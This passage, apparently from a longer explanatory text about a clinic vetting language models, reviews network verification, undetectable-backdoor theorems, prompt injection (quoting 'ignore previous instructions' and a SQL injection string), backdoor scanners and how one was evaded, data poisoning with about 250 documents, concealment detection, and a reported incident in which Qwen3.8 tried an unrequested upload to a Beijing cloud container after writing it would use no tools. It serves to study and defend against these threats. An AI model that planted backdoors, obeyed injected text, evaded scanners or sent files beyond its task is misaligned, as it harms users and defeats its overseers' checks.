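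Each max function whose result is still undecided can double the number of cases to check, so k of them can require 2ᵏ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The paper still verified several properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system made of networks with 300 max functions each.

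By 2025, leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN could prove properties of image classifiers with millions of weights. The benchmarks for that year's International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights. DeepSeek-R1, the model in the Bonn pilot, has 671 billion, nearly 5,000 times as many.

Proofs about neural networks usually establish robustness around one example. For instance, a proof might show that the network still classifies a particular picture as a stop sign if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. That result does not cover any other picture. One set of benchmarks used small text classifiers that recognise, for instance, medical questions. The proof covered a range of values for the numbers that represent a sentence, but not the larger language model that produces those numbers.

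A clinic would need different guarantees. One is that changing the patient's name does not change the search terms. This is precise enough to verify, but the clinic needs it to hold for all letters and all names. A proof for the names in one letter would be progress, but it would not cover other letters. Another is that an email contains only what the recipient should know, and there is no formula for this to give the verifier.

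Rounding errors can also make a verifier's result wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images on which networks changed their answer even though a verifier had declared the networks robust. This happened because the verifier's arithmetic did not exactly match that of the running network.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

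Better tools may extend what verifiers can do, but results on deliberately hidden behaviour show limits that apply to every efficient tool. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays a contractor to train a classifier, such as one that approves loans. A dishonest contractor keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can slightly alter any application so that the classifier gives the answer they want.

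The first theorem covers a customer who can only run the classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. Under that assumption, the contractor can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient method of testing will find even one input on which the backdoored version and the original differ, except with negligible probability. This holds even if the customer has the original for comparison.

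The second theorem covers a customer who also has the weights and the training data. For any efficient test D that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

|Pr[D(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[D(honest) = 1]| is negligible.

The test flags honest classifiers almost exactly as often as backdoored ones. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the length k of the secret key grows. The theorem applies to a training method called random Fourier features and assumes that a problem related to lattice-based cryptography is hard. The paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random units, under a different assumption.

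These are much simpler than a language model, and the second theorem has not been extended to the way developers train large models. The theorems show that a skilled enough contractor could hide a backdoor, and that finding nothing in a scan does not in general rule one out. They are not evidence that any existing model has a backdoor. They also cover only detection. A customer might be able to weaken a backdoor by altering the classifier or its inputs, without knowing whether one exists, or might avoid the problem by controlling the training.

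The paper also shows that a contractor can produce a classifier that nobody can efficiently distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has a close neighbour that the classifier labels differently. Verifiers will therefore probably have to do more than inspect the finished classifier to certify that it is robust.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An outsider who wants the letter may not need a backdoor, because prompt injection can be enough. Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a records system lets staff search by surname and inserts whatever they type into a command:

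```
SELECT * FROM letters WHERE surname = 'Jones'
```

Someone who types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name changes the meaning of the command. It now retrieves every letter where the surname is x or where a equals a, and since a always equals a, that includes all the letters. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language of the command.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection completely. The programmer writes `surname = ?`, and the database works out the structure of the command before it processes the value. Whatever the user types, the database only looks for a patient with that surname. This is a kind of noninterference in the opposite direction, because the structure of the command does not depend on the text that the outsider supplies.

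The clinic would like the same guarantee for an agent. Let A(i, s) be the address to which the agent sends an email, given the clinic's instruction i and an incoming letter s. Then A(i, s) should equal A(i, s′) for any two letters s and s′. But the model receives i and s as one sequence of tokens, with no equivalent of the question mark to separate them.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A developer who thinks of prompt injection as a familiar bug will look for a fix that removes it, and there may never be one. Developers can mark which text is data, or train a model to prioritize its instructions. Both make attacks harder, but the model's design still does not enforce the distinction between data and instructions. Blocking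 known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is weaker still, since an attacker can reword them endlessly.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent may need to follow some of the instructions it reads. For example, a hospital letter may ask the family doctor to repeat a blood test and send the result to a new address. The clinic might want its agent to act on that request, so it cannot simply require the agent to ignore every instruction in the letter. Whether the agent should act depends on who wrote the letter and what they are entitled to ask. The same questions arise about disclosure under contextual integrity.

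David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with more authority than the people who can mislead it. On this view, the clinic should assume that some injected instructions will work, and should use conventional software to limit what the agent can do when that happens. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high.

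## What inspection of the weights can reveal

A clinic that downloads an open-weight model has every number that determines the model's output, so any backdoor in the model is somewhere in those numbers. Rescorla considers it impractical for a customer to find a backdoor by inspecting the weights, and this still seems right for a clinic working alone. But by late 2026, specialists could find planted flaws in small networks, and parts of some triggers in small language models, from the weights alone.

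### Kinds of opacity

People may be unable to tell what a system will do for several reasons, and publishing the weights removes only some of them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reviews how philosophers and social scientists have classified these reasons. Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity: a company or state may keep a system secret, the people affected may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or it may be too large and complex for anyone to follow. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend, is secret but, judging by its documentation, not too complex to understand. If its owner published it, an expert could probably explain it.

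A hosted language model is opaque to the clinic for all three reasons: secrecy, the doctors' lack of expertise, and the model's complexity. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy about them, but not about the training data. The doctors still lack the expertise to interpret the weights, but the clinic can now ask an expert of its own choosing. That expert still has to deal with the model's complexity, which publication does not reduce.

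In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and as essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Many later writers start from this definition. Humphreys was writing about simulations whose calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow, and large language models easily fit the description. Reading DeepSeek-R1's weights at one a second would take about 21,000 years, compared with a year for Firefox's source at one line a second.

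Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements of a process are relevant. If an element is a large step, such as producing the whole summary, a person can know all the elements and the process is not opaque. If an element is a single multiplication, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits the clinic better, because staff there would like to know why a summary left out the bisoprolol and don't need to know the value of a particular weight. A tool that could show them why would make the model less opaque, even if nobody ever inspected most of its weights.

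Another philosopher, Boge, distinguishes between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it has learned. Publishing the weights does little to reduce the first, because very different training can produce the same weights. The toy model with one weight, for example, would end at 4.5 after a single record of 9, just as it did after the records 10 and 4, so nobody could recover the records from the weight. The weights must, however, contain what the network has learned in some form, though it is difficult to extract in a form that people can understand.

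### Why one neuron seldom has one meaning

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. Researchers record the numbers that each layer computes, change some of them while the model is running, and see how the output changes. Freund took a broadly similar approach when he investigated the xz backdoor.

The obvious place to start is the neuron, a unit that computes one of the numbers in a layer. If a particular neuron had a high value whenever a letter mentioned a heart drug, and at no other time, researchers could read a model by labelling its neurons one at a time. This seldom works, because a model can represent more things than it has neurons by using combinations of them. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three topics:

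| Topic in the letter | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart drug | 1 | 0 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Home address | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for a psychiatric diagnosis as for a home address, so someone looking only at that neuron could not tell them apart. But each topic has its own pair of values across two neurons, called a direction.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It converts the neurons' values, x, into a list of numbers that are zero or positive, h₁, h₂ and so on, and then rebuilds the original values from them. In the form used by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, the rebuilt values are

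x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction for feature j, hⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training aims to make x̂ close to x while keeping most of the features at zero. The hope is that each feature will then stand for one thing.

In the toy layer, an autoencoder could set b to zero and compute each hⱼ as the larger of 0 and x · dⱼ. A letter with only a psychiatric diagnosis would then activate only the second feature, at strength 1, and x̂ would equal x. A letter with both a heart drug and a psychiatric diagnosis gives the neurons the values 0.5 and 0.87, the sum of their rows in the table. The autoencoder correctly activates the first two features, but only at strength 0.5, so x̂ is half of x.

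Real autoencoders also fail to rebuild everything, and what they miss may matter. When Antoun and colleagues measured how far removing features weakened a backdoor, they first had to check that the backdoor still worked at least half the time when the rebuilt values replaced the originals, because the reconstruction itself might have stopped it. Even when the reconstruction is good, a person or another model has to infer each feature's meaning from the texts in which it is active, and that inference can be wrong.

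### Recognising a trigger and controlling its effect

Antoun and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models that contain a harmless backdoor. A certain three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. The researchers looked for features that were active after a trigger phrase but not during ordinary translation requests or other text. They scored each feature by its F1, which is 1 if the feature picks out every triggered text and nothing else. In the eight-billion-weight version, individual features often scored close to 1.

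They then tested whether these features caused the switch. For French, removing selected features reduced the rate of switching by up to 79 percentage points, and activating a feature made up to 95% of prompts without the phrase continue in French. For German, one group of runs included a feature with an F1 of 0.946, but activating features produced German at most 7% of the time, and removing them reduced switching by at most 2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on too little German. Features in some parts of the model detected the phrase reliably but had little effect on the text that followed.

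So a feature can be good evidence of a trigger without being a way to disable the backdoor. Earlier work on the same models found that the Latin trigger phrases use the components that handle ordinary French and German. The signal passes through a bottleneck, and disrupting the whole bottleneck can weaken the backdoor but also damage normal abilities. With xz, by contrast, developers could go back to an older version.

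The researchers also knew the trigger, which a clinic would not, and used it to choose the features. They tried a version with 24 billion weights as well, but could not reliably train the autoencoders.

### Language models that audit small networks

In November 2026, several groups tried giving a network's weights to a general-purpose language model and asking what was wrong with the network. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested this on networks that screen radiotherapy plans. Each network receives eight numbers, such as the intended dose to a tumour and the limit for the spinal cord, and should send the plan to a physicist if it breaks any of four rules.

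A network can pass every test for the wrong reason. Suppose every training request that broke the rule about the jaw also broke the one about the maximum dose. The network might learn to check only the maximum dose. It would then answer correctly on every test case drawn from the same source, but miss a patient for whom only the jaw was a problem.

Nusrat and Nusrat planted such flaws in networks with between 433 and 4,801 weights and biases. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the networks' weights and biases, but no data and no way to run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, typically by changing three numbers. It found all 15 flaws that hid a rule or shifted a threshold, but only one of three hidden triggers. It cleared only two of five networks that had no flaws without being pressed for an answer. A clinic that downloads a popular model would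 mostly be hoping to confirm that nothing is wrong with it.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, asked whether seeing the weights was what made such audits work. Their networks predicted deaths within a month of a type of brain haemorrhage, using simulated patients. Some contained a planted relationship, for example that risk rose once a laboratory value passed a threshold. GPT-6 Astra had to find it under different conditions:

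| What the model received | Weights in the network | Runs that found the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, no tools | 353 | 12 of 12 |
| Weights, no tools | 1,217 | 5 of 6 |
| Weights, no tools | 3,457 | 4 of 6 |
| Weights and a calculator | 353 to 38,401 | 27 of 27 |
| Calculator and the network's predictions, no weights | 3,457 and 38,401 | 12 of 12 |

The calculator could run short programs, so the model could try thousands of imaginary patients and see how the prediction changed. Giving it the weights as well made no measurable difference. In another test, the network had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculator, GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all six runs, including three without the weights. An ordinary script also found the group in under a second, but it put the age boundary at 70, and the people who wrote it knew what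 kind of group to look for.

A hospital buying a small prediction model could therefore audit it without asking the vendor for the weights. The result is less encouraging for language models. A network with 20 inputs is easy to explore by trying values, and the planted relationships affected many patients. Trying values would not reveal a rare trigger, such as the five-token sequence described earlier. The weights might provide evidence of such a trigger that queries cannot, but this experiment did not include a rare trigger. DeepSeek-R1 is also about 17 million times larger than the largest network tested. Nusrat and Nusrat cite an experiment closer to the clinic's situation, in which GPT-6 Astra had the weights of two copies of a language model with 270 million weights but could not tell which copy had been trained to agree with its user.

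Even after an accurate reading of the weights, someone must judge what counts as a fault. In networks with no planted relationship, GPT-6 Astra typically listed several "unexpected" relationships that were present but were small accidents of training. Under its default instruction, it declined most requests to find distorted predictions, often on the ground that a prediction can be called distorted only by comparison with a standard. Liu and Yang accept that this is mathematically correct, and removed the refusals by telling the model to choose a reasonable standard itself. For radiotherapy, the standard was a written protocol, and comparing the networks' outputs on test requests with that protocol was enough to detect every flaw. The clinic has no protocol that specifies the right summary for every letter.

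### Scanning for backdoors

The clinic would not know what behaviour to look for in a downloaded language model. Researchers call this kind of open-ended search for undesired behaviour alignment auditing, the subject of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes it as feasible but labour-intensive. Ordinary test scores are little help, because benchmarks in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) did not separate agents with a hidden behaviour from clean ones. Several groups have therefore built scanners that examine the model's internals.

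In February 2026, Microsoft announced a method for detecting backdoors in AI models. It does not require prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect, and relies on three signatures that the company found in backdoored models.

One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next token. When the trigger was present, backdoored models processed it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, which produced a recognisable pattern. Their output also became much less varied. Researchers measure variety by entropy,

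H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. For the three tokens that could follow "Chest pain on" in the earlier example, the entropy at a temperature of 1 is 1.2 bits. If a trigger made one continuation certain, the entropy would be 0.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor more strongly than their other training text, which provides another way to detect them. When the scanner prompts a model with the markers that normally structure a conversation, the model may respond with fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

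Finally, part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often sets off the behaviour, and in some models a single token is enough. This makes the search for triggers far easier, because a scanner can try every token in the vocabulary but not every sequence of five tokens.

The scanner collects the memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, runs the model on them and ranks them by how closely the results match the signatures. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, some clean and some with backdoors that its researchers had added. The company reports that the scanner is effective and has a low false-positive rate, but gives no figures in its announcement. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that what appears to be the same scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and wrongly flagged no clean ones.

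If those figures held for the clinic's model, a clean scan would cut the odds of a backdoor to about an eighth of what they were before, because the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoors. But the figures apply only to backdoors and models like those in the test, and DeepSeek-R1 is nearly 50 times larger than the largest model Microsoft used. Microsoft also states that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. A backdoor that slanted the summary of any letter mentioning a politician would be harder to detect, because it would produce different text for every letter. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a hosted model. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

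### Two other ways of scanning

In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues tested this scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of the memorisation the scanner depends on. This is one case, but it suggests that a model can have a working backdoor without clearly showing one of the three signatures.

One method compares the suspect model with a second model that researchers assume has no hidden behaviour. They train the second model to produce the same internal values as the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the second model learns to imitate only the suspect's normal behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how much the models' internal values differ. Large differences point to topics on which the suspect is doing something unusual.

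One test model in the study had a backdoor that made it insert a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter produced the largest difference, even though those prompts did not express the obsession that triggered the backdoor. An auditor who had never heard of the backdoor would therefore have known where to look. The signal was better than chance for all eight backdoored models.

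The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics for a test prompt to touch on. It also did poorly on a possible bias that nobody had planted for the experiment, censorship of political topics in a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights. None of the relevant groups of prompts ranked in the top ten. All the models had between seven and nine billion weights, and the researchers had included a few groups of prompts that they knew were close to a trigger.

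Khilar went further in November 2026 by looking for triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method applies to fine-tuned models, which somebody has made by training an existing model further. Subtracting the original weights gives the change,

ΔW = W − W_original

and Khilar measured how strongly this change acts on each token in the vocabulary. A trigger's tokens should stand out, because the model has learned to react to them.

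On its own this measurement is almost useless, since further training affects some tokens strongly whatever its purpose. Token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score s with its scores in a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same original:

z = (s − mean of clean scores) / (standard deviation of clean scores)

The method's best guess is the token with the highest z. On two small language models, that guess was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. One of the triggers was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. A random guess would hit one of that trigger's four tokens about once in 12,000 attempts.

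As with the Gaperon features, the method found the trigger but not the mechanism. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The results also cover only small models and an artificial task. Khilar cites other work in which a method for classifying small add-ons to a model as clean or poisoned was perfect for models with 1.5 billion weights but had an AUC of only 0.65 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) for models with 7 billion.

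An attacker who knows about Khilar's method can defeat it. In one test of such an attack, the method found none of the triggers, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Haselhorst and colleagues found their own method harder to evade because their attempts to evade it weakened the backdoor, but they tested this on only one backdoor. Given the undetectable-backdoor theorem, no scanner can be expected to catch every backdoor. But Khilar points out that such theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and cites an argument that backdoors installed by training on poisoned examples should be easier to recover.

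For the clinic, the most serious limit may be the need for a trusted model to compare with. If a stranger has fine-tuned a well-known model on medical letters, the clinic can have someone compare the result with the original. But if the clinic is worried about the original's developer, Khilar's method has no trusted model to subtract. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can use a model from another family, but ordinary differences between two developers' models can then look suspicious too.

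### The model's own explanation

Asking the model why it left out the bisoprolol would be much simpler than inspecting its weights, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that the answer matches what happened when the model wrote the summary. The answer might be that the summary covers only changes in treatment, and that the dose had not changed. This may be true, but it is more text produced by the same weights.

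The clinic can still use the explanation as a hypothesis. Staff could edit the letter so that the dose has changed and run it again. If the drug now appears, the explanation has passed one test; otherwise it was wrong or incomplete. This evidence comes from the experiment, and would be the same if a member of staff had suggested the explanation.

Models sometimes report accurately on their own work. When Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to correct a network within a stated tolerance, it missed the tolerance in several runs and reported this. In runs without tools, it reported that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned and had used a cruder approximation. Liu and Yang could check these statements against the networks. Users of a hosted model may not see its reasoning. Nusrat and Nusrat could record how long Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned but not the text of its reasoning, so they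 tested the claims in its final answers.

A model that conceals something is a harder case. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) set up models to feign ignorance of a topic, such as athletes or wars. They prompted some models to do this and fine-tuned others. They asked the models to write short stories on unrelated subjects and trained a classifier to identify the concealing models from the stories. Ten computer science graduate students tried the same task and were right 64% of the time for a prompted model and 70% for a fine-tuned one.

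The classifier was right more than 95% of the time about smaller models that had learned concealment through training. Those models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, which probably made them easier to detect. When models were instead instructed to conceal, detection was harder, and it became harder still as the models grew. On Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance, even though it had been trained on text from the model it was testing.

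The experiment shows that a large model's ordinary writing may contain no usable sign that it is withholding something. It doesn't show how often models misdescribe their reasoning, because it used stories and not explanations. Ashok and colleagues recommend testing a model where the auditor controls the whole prompt, and want developers to release weights so that outsiders can do this. A clinic with set-up (b) can already rule out a hidden instruction by reading everything its serving code sends to the model. With a hosted model, the provider may add its own instructions before the clinic's text, and the clinic would have to ask what they are.

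## What undisclosed training data leaves unknown in open-weight models

A backdoor scanner checks a finished model for signs of tampering. Someone with the training data could also search for the documents that introduced the backdoor, but most developers of open-weight models don't release that data. DeepSeek, for example, has published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't rebuild the model even though they can run it.

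Many vendors treat conventional software in the same way, letting people download a program free of charge while keeping its source code private. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the comparison in a blog post of November 2024, *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, arguing that for a neural network "the training data is the source code" because the data are how developers program it. Side by side, the two processes look like this:

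binary = compiler(source code)

weights = training program(training data, starting weights)

On this view, an open-weight model is like a free binary. The clinic can copy, run and alter it, but doesn't have the material its makers used to produce it.

### The dispute over "open source" AI

Schneier was objecting to the Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has long maintained the usual definition of open-source software. The new definition requires a developer to release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must list the data that other people can obtain, including for a fee, but only has to describe the rest.

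Critics wanted access to the training data itself. The Free Software Foundation campaigns for users' rights to study and change their software. A few days earlier, it had announced that it would call a machine-learning application free only if the training data and the scripts for processing it gave users the same freedoms as the program. Without the data, nobody can study how the model came to behave as it does.

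"Substantially equivalent" is also a weak standard for security. A developer could hide a backdoor in a model and publish an otherwise honest description of its data. A skilled team could then follow the description and build a model that scores the same on every benchmark. The team's model would meet the standard without containing the backdoor, and nothing in the exercise would reveal the difference.

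Privacy is the first reason not to require developers to publish their training data. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' letters, publishing them would cause the harm that the clinic wants to prevent. The Free Software Foundation accepted that medical data could be a good moral reason for secrecy. It would still call such a model nonfree, but thought that using one might be excusable for a vital job such as diagnosing disease. Copyright causes a similar problem, since the law may let a company train on a text but not republish it.

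The other argument is that people can modify a model without its original training data. The GNU General Public License, a widely used free-software licence, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. Programmers need a program's source code to change it, but people who adapt a language model usually train its weights further on new examples. By the licence's definition, the weights could reasonably count as the model's source. The argument is weaker when someone wants to remove something the model learned from its data. A clinic can teach a downloaded model its own abbreviations in an afternoon, but the dependable way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which requires all the other training documents.

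The Initiative's compromise is a reasonable rule about what people may do with a model, but it is much less useful to a clinic that wants to know what someone may have put into the model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Even if the developer published everything, the clinic would still not have the equivalent of source code. In the five-line program that told employers how long an appointment would last, a reviewer could see from line 2 that the word "psychiatric" changed the notice. A model can generalise from the same training examples in more than one way, so reading them may not show a reviewer how it will behave.

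Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 letters with summaries, and the summaries leave out every drug whose dose has not changed. Those drugs also happen to appear in the last paragraph of each letter. The model might learn to omit drugs with unchanged doses, or to omit whatever is in the last paragraph, since both rules fit all 1,000 examples. Someone reading the examples could not tell which rule the model learned, but could find out by running it on a letter with a new drug in the last paragraph. The model might also learn a different rule if training started from different weights or used the letters in a different order.

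Training data are therefore better evidence of where a behaviour came from than of what a model will do next. An investigator can search the data for a patient's name, count how often a suspicious phrase occurs, or see who supplied a batch of documents. With only the weights, an investigator can do these things badly or not at all.

### Records and errors nobody can look up

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong et al., 2025) examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from the web, and found passports, credit cards and job applications belonging to real people. The researchers could search the collection only because it was public, which also meant that anyone else could download the same documents.

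If a model's training data is undisclosed, a patient whose records leaked onto the web cannot find out whether the model was trained on them. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, is a partial substitute for disclosure, but it is unreliable for most individuals. The publisher of a base model may also be able to recover data that someone else later uses to fine-tune it.

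Undisclosed data can contain mistakes too. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell and colleagues, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". Scanning software had apparently read straight across two columns of a 1950s paper, joining "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". Several language models completed passages from the source text with the phrase. The researchers thought the models had most likely learned it from a large public copy of the web, but they couldn't confirm this because the companies had not published their training data.

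### About 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can also corrupt training data deliberately, as the scanning software did by accident. Data poisoning is the addition of documents to a training set to change what a model learns. The attacker might be the developer, an employee, or a stranger who publishes web pages and waits for the developer to collect them.

Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed share of the training data to poison a model, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight.

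Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The aim was for the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and to behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked in models of all four sizes, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or roughly one token in 29,000 of the smallest model's training data and one in 620,000 of the largest's.

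Anyone could publish 250 web pages, so the result makes poisoning look much more practical than it did. The poisoned models only learned to produce gibberish, though, which is easy to teach and measure and of little use to somebody who wants the clinic's letters. The main experiment also examined models before they were trained to be assistants, and that training might weaken a backdoor. DeepSeek-R1 has about 50 times as many weights as the largest model tested, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough at that size. An attacker would also have to get the documents past whatever filters the developer uses.

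A backdoor more useful to an attacker might insert a security hole into programs that the model writes. In *6th May 2025*, a post about an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, Willison (2025) calls the secrecy of training data the root problem here. Outsiders who have only the weights cannot conclusively rule out such a backdoor. If they also had the data, they could at least search for odd strings that recur in a few hundred documents. That search would probably find Souly and colleagues' gibberish, but it would be much less likely to find 250 plausible programming tutorials that all recommend the same subtly unsafe method.

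### The Qwen upload attempt

A dispute in October 2026 about the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next shows how much can depend on training records that only the developer has. The Chinese company Alibaba had released the model in August. *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (The Next Web, 2026) describes it as an open-weight preview of the design that Alibaba plans to use for its next generation of models.

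The Canadian AI company Cohere was running the model as an agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no outside connection. The task was to write a rule that detects malicious file downloads, and it came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests agents on security analysts' work. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October, reports that the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The model then tried to send a file to a storage container in Beijing.

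Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a container on Alibaba's cloud service and checked whether the upload had worked. The sandbox had blocked it. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

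Cohere reports a rate of fewer than one call in 100,000 in its tests. At that rate, a service that handles ten million agent turns a week could make up to 100 such calls weekly. A clinic would be unlikely to find this behavior by testing. Even if the rate were exactly one in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 trials would include no such call, and the clinic would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing one.

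The model wrote that it would use no tools, but its commands appear in the same record. This mismatch is better evidence that written reasoning is a poor guide to what an agent will do next than that the model was hiding a plan, because a model hiding a plan probably wouldn't have displayed the commands.

Outside researchers thought the behaviour was probably left over from training. Developers train agents on tasks in many practice environments, which are simulated computers with files, tools and a way of scoring the result. According to the Indian Express, the researchers argued that if many of Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on the company's own cloud servers, the model would learn to save files there and might occasionally do so without being asked.

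Alibaba had the means to train a model this way. Ball, in *Joy & Curiosity #47*, quotes the company as saying it trained an earlier model, Qwen3-Coder, using 20,000 environments running in parallel on Alibaba Cloud. This makes the explanation easy to believe, though it doesn't show that any of those environments uploaded test strings to Beijing or that Alibaba trained the newer model similarly. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang also acknowledged that Cohere's models had picked up strange habits in training simulators.

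To find out what set off the behaviour, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model used a special address from which programs on cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere took this as an attempt to obtain credentials, although the sandbox had none. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing an address on Cohere's watch list rose from 0.5% to 23%.

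Critics replied that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour and had not measured how often it occurs naturally. The objection is right about these percentages. The natural rate is a product:

P(watched address) = P(command begins this way) × P(watched address | command begins this way)

Cohere's experiment estimated only the second factor. If the model began such a command once in 50,000 turns, a figure of 23% would mean one request to a watched address in about 217,000 turns. However, the objection does not apply to the first attempt. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports Cohere's answer that this attempt happened without such help.

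After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released the raw traces of its tests and a script for repeating them. One initially sceptical researcher examined the traces and found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent. Cohere sells models to governments and could gain from restrictions on Chinese ones, which is a reason to prefer the traces to the company's summary.

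The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that Cohere's post gave two possible explanations for the reported upload attempt, harmless remnants of training or a deliberate mechanism for calling home, without claiming to know the cause. The article adds that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say which is right. Neither Cohere's post nor the early reports included a reply from Alibaba.

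The remnant seems much more likely than a deliberate mechanism. A thief would want the contents of the machine, but the model tried to send a placeholder. A deliberate mechanism would also be a poor one if it ran less than once in 100,000 calls and used an address that pointed straight back to the model's maker. Still, a careful thief might try a short test upload first, so the traces alone cannot rule out theft.

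Alibaba's training records could settle much of it. The critics would be right if the same container, or others named in the same style, appeared in thousands of practice environments as the usual place to save files. The records might also show a set-up routine that lists a folder, checks the tools and uploads a test string, as the model did. Examples that rewarded the model for sending out private files under some unusual condition would be strong evidence of a backdoor. Finding neither kind of evidence would prove less, because a company with something to hide could publish incomplete records. Alibaba has not released records of this kind. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data and methods of a larger model in the same family as undisclosed.

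The clinic's set-up matters more than whether a model uploads a letter because of a bad habit or a backdoor, since the letter is equally exposed either way. In set-up (b), no software would run the upload command, but in set-up (c), an agent with ordinary internet access might send the file. Blocking unknown addresses would stop the upload whatever its cause, so the clinic wouldn't have to guess what Alibaba intended.

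### What developers disclose

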